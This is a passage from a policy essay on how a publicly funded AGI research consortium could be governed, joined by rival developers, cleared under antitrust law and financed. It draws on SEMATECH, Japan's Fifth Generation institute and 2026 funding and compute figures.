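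Funding from several governments would limit how much of the budget any one of them could threaten. If five governments each contributed $2 billion a year, the loss of one would cost the consortium 10% of its budget instead of 50%. However, the others might not make up the difference. In March 2025 the Trump administration cut off the foreign broadcasters that the United States finances (Stelter, 2026, *Judge says Kari Lake unlawfully ran USAGM, voids Voice of America layoffs*). The EU offered one of them, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, €5.5 million, less than a twentieth of the roughly $142 million it normally received from Washington each year. Foreign funders would also expect access to the research, which could give an American administration a security reason to intervene.

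Limits on termination have the most mixed record. The removal rules in the Institute of Peace's statute did not keep its directors in office, but a different kind of rule protected Michael Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, a government-funded international broadcaster. A 2021 law requires an advisory board to approve his removal. Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, so it could not approve anything. Officials tried to remove Abramowitz anyway in August 2025, and he sued. On 10 November 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the order protecting him, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

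This ruling came after *Slaughter*, and the judges thought the two compatible. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) explains that the President keeps ultimate control because he can dismiss members of the advisory board, who can remove the director. But he has to act through the board, and new members need the Senate's consent. So a rule that requires a second body's approval for dismissal may survive where a rule that forbids dismissal does not.

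Abramowitz kept his position but could not do his job, because the administration had put him and about 1,300 colleagues on leave in 2025. The broadcaster was nearly silent for a time. Congress helped the agency more directly by giving it half a billion dollars more for 2026 than its leadership had requested. An AGI laboratory that stood idle for a year and a half while its director won in court would have lost its researchers and its place at the frontier.

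The consortium's contract should restrict the government's right to terminate less than Natcast's agreement did, because those restrictions gave Lutnick a reason to attack Natcast's founding instead. It would be better to let the government leave if it gives, for example, twelve months' notice and pays for commitments already made. At the example's budget, the notice period would be worth $10 billion. A new administration could then keep its election promises without having to prove that the consortium should never have existed.

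### Why an elected government should be able to interfere

All these safeguards are meant to frustrate people whom voters have chosen. The majority in *Slaughter* considers this the main fault of independent agencies, arguing that if power is badly used, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The D.C. Circuit similarly reasoned that the people had elected Trump and not the Institute's directors. The White House complained that the Institute cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had not brought peace. Whether or not that was fair, a government is entitled to ask what it gets for its money, and the consortium would receive 200 times as much as the Institute did.

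The democratic objection to independence is stronger for AGI because the work would affect everyone. A party might win an election after promising to stop the work or direct it towards medicine. If nine private directors could carry on as before with $10 billion a year of public money, they would be overriding the voters' decision.

The majority also argues that agencies protected from the President are still subject to politics, through the influence of Congress. Protecting a consortium from the government would likewise shift influence from the department to the four member companies, which voters cannot dismiss either.

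According to the ABA Journal, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that Congress had set up such commissions so that experts from both parties would make technical decisions. Congress is also elected. It created and funded the Institute of Peace, and one president reversed that decision without a new law. CPB's supporters lost in a recorded vote of both houses, which is much easier to defend. So the democratic objection is a good reason to let a legislature close or redirect the consortium, but a weaker reason to let a president do so alone.

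Safeguards also protect bad managers. In December 2024, months before Kyle's letter, more than 90 Turing employees wrote to the trustees that they had lost confidence in the institute's leaders. The chief executive stayed until Kyle intervened. Kyle's threat to the institute's income was crude, but some of those employees may have welcomed the result. The consortium would have the same problem if it copied CPB's bylaw. Removing one of nine directors would take six votes from the other eight, so an incompetent director with three loyal friends on the board could not be removed.

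The consortium should therefore have other ways to remove bad directors. Its members could dismiss a director if three of the four developers and two of the three universities agreed, so neither the companies nor the universities could do it alone. The supervisor could ask a court to remove a director for serious misconduct, and the director could challenge the evidence.

It also helps to separate the government's power to stop the work from its power to direct it. The government can already order a stop on safety grounds through the supervisor, and it could end the funding with notice, neither of which requires a seat on the board. Directing the research is more dangerous because a government could turn the laboratory against its opponents. The founders should therefore let the government direct the research only through new legislation or when the funding agreement is renewed.

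With a renewal every five years, though, a government could serve a full term without negotiating the research goals. If AGI were two years away, the laboratory might finish before any newly elected government could negotiate them. Renewal every two years would give voters a say soon enough, but the directors would spend much of their time worrying about the next negotiation, as the Alan Turing Institute's trustees had to in 2025.

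## Bringing in competing companies: membership, antitrust law and intellectual property

A consortium whose members choose its directors must first attract members, and the leading developer, which it needs most, has the least reason to join. That company would give up its head start, some of its research secrets and the freedom to decide when to train and release models. In return, it would share the cost of research, learn from the other members and be able to pause without losing ground to them. Companies that are behind would gain more, because they would receive better technology than they contributed.

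How much the leading company gives up by joining depends on how long its lead would otherwise have lasted. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If they are right, the leader's secrets are worth little after a few months, so it risks less by sharing them. But its followers can also catch up without joining or paying dues.

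### Why the leader stays out

Suppose four developers are considering joining the example consortium. The profits below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. If all four join, they build their products on the same models, and each earns 12 before paying dues of 2.5.

| Company | Profit if nobody joins | Profit if all four join | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 20 | 9.5 | −10.5 |
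| Second | 8 | 9.5 | +1.5 |
| Third | 5 | 9.5 | +4.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 9.5 | +6.5 |

Together the companies earn 38 instead of 36, because they no longer pay for the same research four times. The other three gain 12.5 between them, so they could compensate the leader for the 10.5 it loses by joining and still be better off. They might pay this as licence fees for its existing technology, although a court could suspect them of paying their strongest rival to stop competing.

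The leader would do even better if the others joined without it. If their joint research reduced its profit from 20 to 14, it would still earn more than 9.5. The other three would each have to pay dues of 3.3 and do without the best technology, so they might earn only 7. The second company, which made 8 alone, would then probably stay out too, leaving a consortium of the two weakest developers, which would not slow the race.

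A government can change the leader's decision in several ways.

| Inducement | Leader's profit inside | Leader's profit outside | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 14 | No |
| Public money pays all the members' dues | 12 | 14 | No |
| Only members can buy the newest chips, which halves the leader's profit outside | 9.5 | 7 | Yes |
| A legal duty to join, with a penalty of 5 a year for refusing | 9.5 | 9 | Yes |

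Paying the dues would cost the public another $10 billion a year and still fail. Restricting outsiders' access to chips works in this example if it cuts the profit the leader could make outside the consortium by about a third or more. The government would have to impose the restriction, because members who persuaded chip makers to refuse outsiders would be organising a boycott. A legal duty to join guarantees only formal membership, since a reluctant company could pay its dues but send its weakest researchers and keep its best ideas to itself.

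Timing can also help. If the companies did not yet know which of them would lead, each could expect an average of 9 outside the consortium (36 divided by four) and 9.5 inside it, so all of them would join. Founders should therefore recruit members before one company is clearly ahead, or ask them to sign commitments that take effect two model generations later.

The example also leaves out fear of a disaster. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, reducing the annual chance of losing the whole company by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion a year to Anthropic's shareholders, far more than the 4.5 that the leader gives up by joining. This may be one reason leading companies were calling for coordination in September 2026. But joining reduces the danger only if the other dangerous developers join too.

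### SEMATECH

Leading companies joined SEMATECH, an American research consortium for chip manufacturing, because Japanese competitors had overtaken all of them. Its 14 original members included IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T. They incorporated it in August 1987 as a Delaware non-profit, and Congress agreed that December to pay up to half the costs. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) said that the government had contributed $848 million and the members $863 million. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent a non-voting observer to the board.

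SEMATECH set its dues so that no company would dominate. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) gives the approved formula as 1% of a member's semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the members' half of the budget, or $15 million. In the example consortium, each developer pays 25% of the members' half, so it could do more damage by leaving than a SEMATECH member could.

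SEMATECH first planned to do production research in its own factory. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) describes a first phase of making two types of memory chip at factory scale, followed by chips with smaller features in 1990. More than 80% of the budget was to stay inside the consortium. But in 1989, an internal study found that the members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, who were in danger of going out of business.

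SEMATECH then moved much of its money to improving those suppliers' equipment. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), and by 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. All the members needed good equipment, and they could improve it together without revealing everything about how they made their own chips. Members of an AGI consortium would find it harder to work together without revealing secrets, because they compete in frontier training. Joint research on security, monitoring and testing would resemble what worked at SEMATECH much more than a joint frontier model would.

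The members still disagreed about whether SEMATECH was worth the money. Flamm and Wang count three withdrawals in 1992, and GAO names LSI Logic and Micron among the companies that left that year. Outsiders had less reason to pay because they could buy the improved equipment too. SEMATECH's contracts at first gave members the exclusive right to buy the equipment for a year. But suppliers needed to sell worldwide, so in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive it first. Most of the executives GAO interviewed at ten chip makers outside the consortium said their companies were too small to afford the minimum dues.

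GAO complained that nobody had decided when public funding should end. SEMATECH's officials suggested continuing the funding until one of the largest members withdrew for lack of benefits. Under that rule, any of the example consortium's four developers could end $10 billion a year in public funding by leaving. In July 1994 SEMATECH's board chose to forgo federal funds, and the last $50 million came in fiscal year 1996. The remaining members then paid more than before, and the consortium later admitted foreign companies.

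It is hard to tell how much SEMATECH achieved. American chip makers regained the largest share of the world market in 1992, but in July of that year GAO found that the consortium's part in the recovery was unclear. The companies had also done well in microprocessors, where Japanese competition was weaker. SEMATECH cited $34.7 billion in taxes from its members as the government's return on its investment, but the companies would have owed most of those taxes anyway.

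Economists have also had difficulty measuring Sematech's effects. In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) argue that some public support may be justified because a significant part of what one chip maker learns about production spills over to others, although most stays inside the company. In a separate study, they estimated that Sematech membership slightly reduced companies' own research spending. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of that study's results and found that it had swapped two sets of regressions. When they added 46 companies and five more years of data, members still seemed to spend somewhat less on research, but the margins of error were very large.

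Spending could fall even if SEMATECH succeeded. If four companies replace four identical $1 billion projects with a single shared one, they spend $3 billion less and learn just as much. Flamm and Wang consider the members' willingness to keep paying after 1996 the only certain evidence that many found SEMATECH worthwhile. This is good evidence of private value, but it does not show that taxpayers needed to pay half the cost for the first eight years.

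Companies that pay for research also want to use it soon. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, SEMATECH spent about 80% of its research money on projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. When DARPA proposed to fund individual projects instead, SEMATECH's officials worried that the work would shift to technology ten years away. The example consortium's members would probably have the same preference, which could leave little money for safety research with no early commercial use.

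### Japan's Fifth Generation institute

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had the opposite problem with the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a non-profit that it set up in Tokyo in 1982. ICOT did long-term research, but the companies showed little interest in using it. The ministry wanted a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. ICOT's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. They planned machines with many processors to do this quickly.

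Eight manufacturers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba, sent researchers to ICOT, usually for three or four years, and built its machines under contract. ICOT began with about 40 people and grew to about 100. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from the ministry's laboratory and insisted on young researchers. The ministry had hoped that the companies would share the cost, but it paid almost all of the roughly ¥54 billion (more than $400 million) spent on the project over eleven years.

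ICOT's researchers built working parallel machines with up to 512 processors, an operating system and a programming language for them, and experimental programs for legal reasoning and genetics. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. But that June, Andrew Pollack wrote in the New York Times that the project had failed to produce technology Japan's computer industry wanted.

This was partly because ordinary workstations improved so fast that specialised machines lost much of their advantage. Customers also wanted computers that ran their existing software, and ICOT's machines required an unfamiliar language. The companies had little of their own money at stake, so they could treat ICOT as the ministry's project and concentrate on products for their customers. Many of the returning researchers had learned useful skills, but their employers had no business that needed a logic-programming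 computer.

AGI would be much easier to sell than ICOT's machines, so the members would probably not ignore a successful model. But the consortium could choose one technical approach, fund it for ten years and miss a better one outside. Members who paid part of the cost would have a reason to notice and object, so there is a good argument for charging dues even if the government could afford the whole budget. To protect long-term work from these same members, the public half of the money could fund safety research that they are not allowed to redirect.

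### The Genesis Mission

The American government has found an easier way to involve competing AI companies. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to speed up science with AI, using the data and supercomputers of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Energy Department leads the mission, and the order created no separate legal entity to run it. The department works with companies through agreements, such as cooperative research contracts.

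In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such memoranda normally state what the parties hope to do together, and the parties sign separate contracts for the work itself. Townhall reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the mission. That is less than a single developer would owe the example consortium each year.

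This arrangement shows that rivals will contribute to the same public programme if each can deal with the government separately. They do not have to share a board, a budget or a frontier model, and they can keep their secrets from one another. Because they remain separate, however, the mission does little about the race between them. It also lacks independence, because the department decides its purpose and a new administration could change or end it without removing any directors.

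### What American antitrust law protects

Companies that form a consortium must first make sure their agreement is legal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements purely to limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

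Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. Under this law, now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

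The notification names the members and describes the venture's nature and aims, and the Justice Department publishes a notice. Members must also report later changes. In the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025), the National Spectrum Consortium, which had become a non-profit the year before, reported that 23 organisations had joined and more than 100 had left.

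Notification does not amount to approval, so the government can still sue, a judge can order the members to stop, and customers can win damages. The Act generally does not cover agreements on marketing. It also generally does not cover restrictions on members' other research, unless the members reasonably need them to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results.

This exclusion is a serious difficulty for the example consortium, which can slow the race only if its members promise to stop their own frontier training. The members could argue that any member that kept training would use the consortium's secrets. That argument would justify a ban on using those secrets, but probably not a ban on all frontier training.

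| What the companies agree to do | Does the Act cover it? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test models together and share information about threats | Probably | Low risk if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Train one frontier model together | Probably | Rule of reason, with their combined market share as the main concern |
| Train one together and end their own frontier training | The promise to end it is probably outside | Depends on whether the joint project really needs the promise |
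| Keep separate laboratories and all slow down | No | Possibly illegal without further inquiry |
| Each obey a government order to stop | It does not need to | No agreement between competitors |

A promise outside the Act can still be lawful. Courts often let the founders of a joint business agree not to compete with it if the business could not work properly otherwise. The members would therefore face less legal risk if they moved their researchers and computers into the consortium than if they kept four separate laboratories and agreed to slow them down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* makes a similar distinction between jointly investing in safety and collectively slowing development. But if four of the country's five main frontier developers combined their research completely, the authorities could examine the consortium as a merger.

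A court is unlikely to accept safety as a reason for the members to compete less. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The consortium's lawyers would do better to argue that the members can together develop something that none of them could develop alone.

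### The request for an exemption

Dario Amodei of Anthropic acknowledged these risks when he called for slower development in September 2026. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on checkpoints that a model must pass before they develop it further. He also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, and mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as narrow. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

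Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the large companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, officials from the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption.

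Four subscribers to AI services sued over the alleged slowdown, claiming it would make their subscriptions less valuable. They agree that AI development needs to slow down but do not want the companies to arrange it privately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Sam Altman responded to Amodei's call by saying OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

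Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the large laboratories of forming a cartel, accepts that AI needs safety rules. CNA quotes him as saying the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". The example consortium is open to this objection because Cohere could not afford dues of $2.5 billion a year, and the members would be the first to learn what evidence the supervisor accepts in a safety case. The objection is another reason to leave rule-making to the supervising department. The consortium should also give other developers its safety results for free. GAO suggested an associate membership for small companies at SEMATECH, and a cheap one limited to safety research would suit Cohere.

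Lawyers disagree about how much companies may already do. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the laboratories made their position worse by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have proposed joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. His argument makes economic sense, but a judge would have to accept a prediction about a disaster that has not happened.

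Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined car makers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The consortium's safety rules should therefore be a minimum that any member may exceed.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of an investigation may deter even useful cooperation, so general guidance from the authorities would help. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. One proposal would set a 25% market-share threshold for joint research, which the example consortium would almost certainly far exceed. The Mercatus Center would look instead at whether a collaboration was likely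 to restrict output or suppress innovation, which would help joint research but not an agreed slowdown. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether such a slowdown needed special protection.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, believes that companies have options besides a waiver (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a particular plan but does not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. This protection would be stronger, but it would bring the consortium closer to the government.

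The best solution for the example consortium is for Congress to include a narrow antitrust exemption in the statute that authorises it. The exemption would cover only the members' promise to end their own frontier training, not prices or products. It should also override state law, because California has just passed its own ban on monopolisation, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). If Congress refused, the supervisor could still use a licensing law to order each developer separately to stop frontier training.

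### Terms of membership

The leader will probably ask for votes in proportion to what it contributes, while the followers will want equal votes. As a compromise, the four developers could name four directors and the three universities three, and those seven could choose two independent directors. Since a large training run needs six of the nine votes, the developers' directors could block one if all four agreed, but they would need two more votes to approve one. Company directors should not see one another's product plans, and they should leave the room when the board discusses a licence for their own company.

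Each member would also bring background technology, meaning patents and know-how that it owned before joining or developed separately. The consortium needs a free licence to use this technology for research. A member that wants to use another's background technology in its own products should negotiate a separate fee, which would compensate the leading company without giving it extra votes. But members may not be free to grant these licences. According to aicentral, Microsoft holds intellectual property rights in OpenAI's work until 2032, so OpenAI might need Microsoft's consent before contributing anything.

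Patents matter less than researchers' practical knowledge. About 60% of SEMATECH's technical staff came from its member companies, typically for two years, and took what they learned back with them. GAO found that 14 of the 19 returning employees it interviewed considered their time there valuable. If a developer sent its best people to the AGI consortium, they could likewise leak the developer's knowledge to the consortium and the consortium's knowledge to the developer. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so the consortium should expect ideas to spread and restrict only its most dangerous results to small, permanent teams.

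The consortium should own the research it pays for and license it to all members on equal terms. The government will also want a licence. The Defense Department could use SEMATECH's technology as if it were a member, but the same right to an AGI would let the armed forces use it for almost anything. The founders should limit the government's licence to purposes named in the charter and require a separate agreement for military use.

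Model weights should stay in the consortium's data centres. If all four developers received copies, the weights could be stolen from five places instead of one, and the consortium could no longer withdraw a dangerous model. Members could use approved models remotely, on the consortium's computers. Tax law and antitrust law both favour giving outsiders access at the same time as members, but then a company might see no reason to pay dues. Members would still vote on the research programme and have researchers trained in the laboratory. If these benefits are not enough to bring in the leading developer, the founders will need the restriction on chips.

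Universities will insist on publishing. The consortium could release safety methods promptly and give reviewers 60 days to object to publishing anything that would help others build more powerful systems. Members should have no right to delay a paper for commercial reasons, because a company could otherwise suppress results that made its own products look unsafe.

Exit terms matter most when one member pulls ahead of the others. SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving. If a developer paid dues of $2.5 billion a year, the same rule would guarantee the consortium $5 billion after the developer gave notice. The developer should lose access to new research and to the models as soon as it gives notice, but keep its licence to earlier results. The consortium should keep its licence to the developer's background technology. Otherwise a company could join, learn what the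 others know and leave just before the decisive training run.

The founders could also bar members from training frontier models for a year after they leave. This ban would need the same exemption as the promise to stop training during membership, and a company that believed it was about to develop AGI might break it and pay the damages. Only the supervisor's power to refuse a training licence would reliably stop that company, so developers inside and outside the consortium should need the same licence.

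## Paying for computing power and staff

Even if four developers join and pay their dues, $20 billion a year may not keep the consortium at the frontier. That depends on whether the budget has to match the cost of a single training run, a year of computing for research, or the data centres that companies build for both research and customers. People often confuse these costs.

### What frontier development costs

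The final training run of a model costs much less than the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was multiplying by about 2.4 each year and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. The example consortium could pay for several such runs a year, but it would also have to pay for the many experiments researchers need to find out which model is worth training. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a small part of this went to the final training runs of the models it released.

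Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models, or almost $12 billion at an annual rate. This was about five times as much as a year earlier.

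OpenAI spends more, but its published totals combine research with everything else. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) takes its $45 billion figure from unnamed people who know the company's finances. An investor presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* put 2026 revenue at $36 billion. If both figures are right, they add up to spending of about $81 billion this year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $105 billion and a further cash shortfall of $40 billion in 2027, which implies spending of about $145 billion.

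Investment in data centres is even larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the companies' own plans for 2026 as of October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Much of this equipment will serve customers of cloud services, search engines and social networks. Anthropic rents computers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so adding these investment plans to the developers' research budgets would count some machines twice.

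### What each budget would buy

The most detailed public estimate for a new non-commercial laboratory is in *CERN for AI*, the report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues that preceded the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint. They estimated that a European laboratory would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, on at most five campuses to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

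| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | Mark-ups of 28% within racks and 15% between them | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
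| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

They rounded the result to €30–35 billion. The electricity figure looks too high, since their own assumptions give about €0.9 billion, but this hardly affects the total. The timing of the spending matters more, because chips, connections and buildings make up €24.5 billion, or 78% of the total, and the laboratory has to pay for most of them before its first large training run. The example consortium could not cover this from its first year's income.

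The estimate is also already out of date. Under its contract with SpaceXAI, just one of its suppliers, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity. At that rate, €35 billion would last eleven months.

The next table treats one euro as one dollar and uses $200 billion for Google. Natcast's $7.4 billion was for chip research, so it shows only how much the American government has been willing to promise a non-profit consortium.

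| Budget | Per year | Compared with Anthropic's research computing ($11.9 billion a year) | Compared with OpenAI's spending in 2026 ($81 billion) | Compared with Google's planned investment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natcast: $7.4 billion over about ten years | $0.74 billion | 6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| CERN for AI: €35 billion over three years | $11.7 billion | 98% | 14% | 6% |
| Example consortium | $20 billion | 169% | 25% | 10% |

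The comparison with Anthropic overstates the example consortium's position, because the consortium could not spend its whole budget on computing. If it employed 3,000 people at an average cost of $1 million, put $1 billion a year into its reserve and spent another $1 billion on security, evaluators and administration, it would have $15 billion left for computing, which is 126% of Anthropic's figure.

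Anthropic is also about to spend far more. It has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. If research takes two-thirds of the $70.7 billion, the same share as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research computing will cost about $47 billion that year. The consortium's $15 billion would be 32% of that. This projection is rough, because Anthropic might give more of the new capacity to customers. Even so, a budget that looks generous when the founders write the charter could easily be too small by the time the laboratory opens.

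### Where a non-profit could find the money

Frontier AI companies have mostly raised money by selling shares. Anthropic's listing brought in a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), enough to fund the example consortium for four years. Investors paid this because they expect a share of future profits, which a non-profit is not allowed to offer. OpenAI turned to investors for this reason. The consortium has to combine several sources, each of which can provide less money.

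Public money would be the largest source of funding. The American half of the budget, $10 billion a year, is more than the National Science Foundation's entire annual budget in recent years. The EU's main research programme has over €95 billion for seven years, or about €13.6 billion a year, and a CERN for AI would need 86% of that yearly amount. Juijn and colleagues therefore think it unrealistic to rely on moving money within the EU budget. They suggest that the member states borrow jointly, as they did for more than €700 billion during the pandemic, or pool their money with companies. Borrowing would require a repayment plan, so the laboratory would have to earn an income.

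Computing contracts can also last much longer than government funding. Congress approves most money one year at a time, and federal officials generally may not promise money it has not yet granted. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs for ten years and its contract with Google for more than seven, and both require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. If the consortium signed a seven-year lease at $5 billion a year, it would owe $35 billion while relying on a grant that Congress might not renew. The consortium could look for shorter commitments. Anthropic, for example, can leave its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, but it also says that computing bought at short notice typically costs more per unit.

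Some possible members could pay the dues more easily than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, enough to pay dues of $2.5 billion a year for 52 years. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than its business generated and Meta $2.1 billion more, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. If investors lost patience with such spending, managers would probably cut dues to the consortium before they cut spending on their own laboratories.

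The dues could be much higher if the members ended their own frontier training. A company in Anthropic's position would save almost $12 billion a year in research computing but pay the consortium $2.5 billion. If four developers each contributed what Anthropic was spending on research computing in early 2026, the consortium would receive $47 billion a year, enough to match Anthropic's projected research computing without any public money. Founders should therefore set dues as a share of the research spending that each member gives up, because a fixed sum would leave the consortium short of money and the members with cash for a rival project.

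Members could pay partly in computing time, but the charter would need a rule for valuing it. If a company valued its computing time at a list price 50% above cost, it could cover $2.5 billion in dues with computing time that cost it $1.67 billion. Members would also be reluctant to lend their best chips, which they could use to serve paying customers. Anthropic, for example, says its customers want more computing than it has, and in the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing.

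Paying members for computing creates a different conflict. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that OpenAI's costs came to $34 billion in 2025 and that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and one of its investors. A member that paid the consortium $2.5 billion in dues and received $4 billion in rent for computing would gain more from large training runs than from cautious ones. That member's director should have no vote on computing contracts, and the consortium should compare the member's price with outside offers.

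The same boom has made philanthropy a serious possibility. Anthropic's seven co-founders are each worth more than $20 billion and have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Those pledges are worth at least $112 billion in total. An endowment of that size paying out 4% a year would give the consortium about $4.5 billion annually. But the founders will probably prefer to support many causes, and the sum depends on a volatile share price. Other members would also object to a laboratory that relied on the founders of one competitor, whose gift would shrink if the consortium slowed that competitor down.

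The consortium could borrow, as universities and hospitals do. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Those companies can reassure lenders with their large profits, whereas the consortium would have grants and dues that others could withdraw, and chips that lose value quickly.

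Suppose it nevertheless borrowed $24.5 billion for a cluster like the European one and repaid it in three equal annual instalments at 6% interest. Each instalment would be

24.5 × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06⁻³) ≈ $9.2 billion,

or 46% of the annual budget. If the laboratory stopped work for six months on safety grounds, it would still owe $4.6 billion for that time. A government guarantee would make the loan cheaper, but taxpayers would then lose money if a long pause led to a default, and the supervisor would hear about it from the finance ministry.

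The laboratory could earn its own income by selling services. The Centre for Future Generations expects its laboratory to license technology and rent out computing capacity, though core contributions from governments and companies would still cover most of its costs. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki also propose shareholders who would receive dividends from commercial models. A non-profit could not pay those dividends, though it could still make the sales.

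An American charity generally pays no tax on royalties or on research for the federal government, but it pays corporate tax on profits from a regular business unrelated to its purpose. Profits from renting spare chips to companies would usually be taxable. The tax would be tolerable, but the greater danger is that a charity can lose its exemption altogether if unrelated business becomes too large a part of what it does. The law sets no exact percentage.

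Commercial success would create problems beyond tax. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for service, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the consortium would need about $15 billion in sales to replace the $10 billion it gets from the government. That is nearly what Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026. The consortium would need salespeople, customer support and a steady supply of new products, and it would compete with its own dues-paying members.

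Rental income could also fall when the consortium needed it most. Juijn and colleagues say that if the laboratory fell behind, it could recover most of its investment by renting its chips to companies and academics who were short of them. That was reasonable in 2024, but by December 2026 The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates. If demand for AI fell, members would want to cut their dues just as the consortium's spare chips lost value. Founders can reduce this risk by leasing some of the computing capacity instead of buying it all, since a tenant benefits when rents fall.

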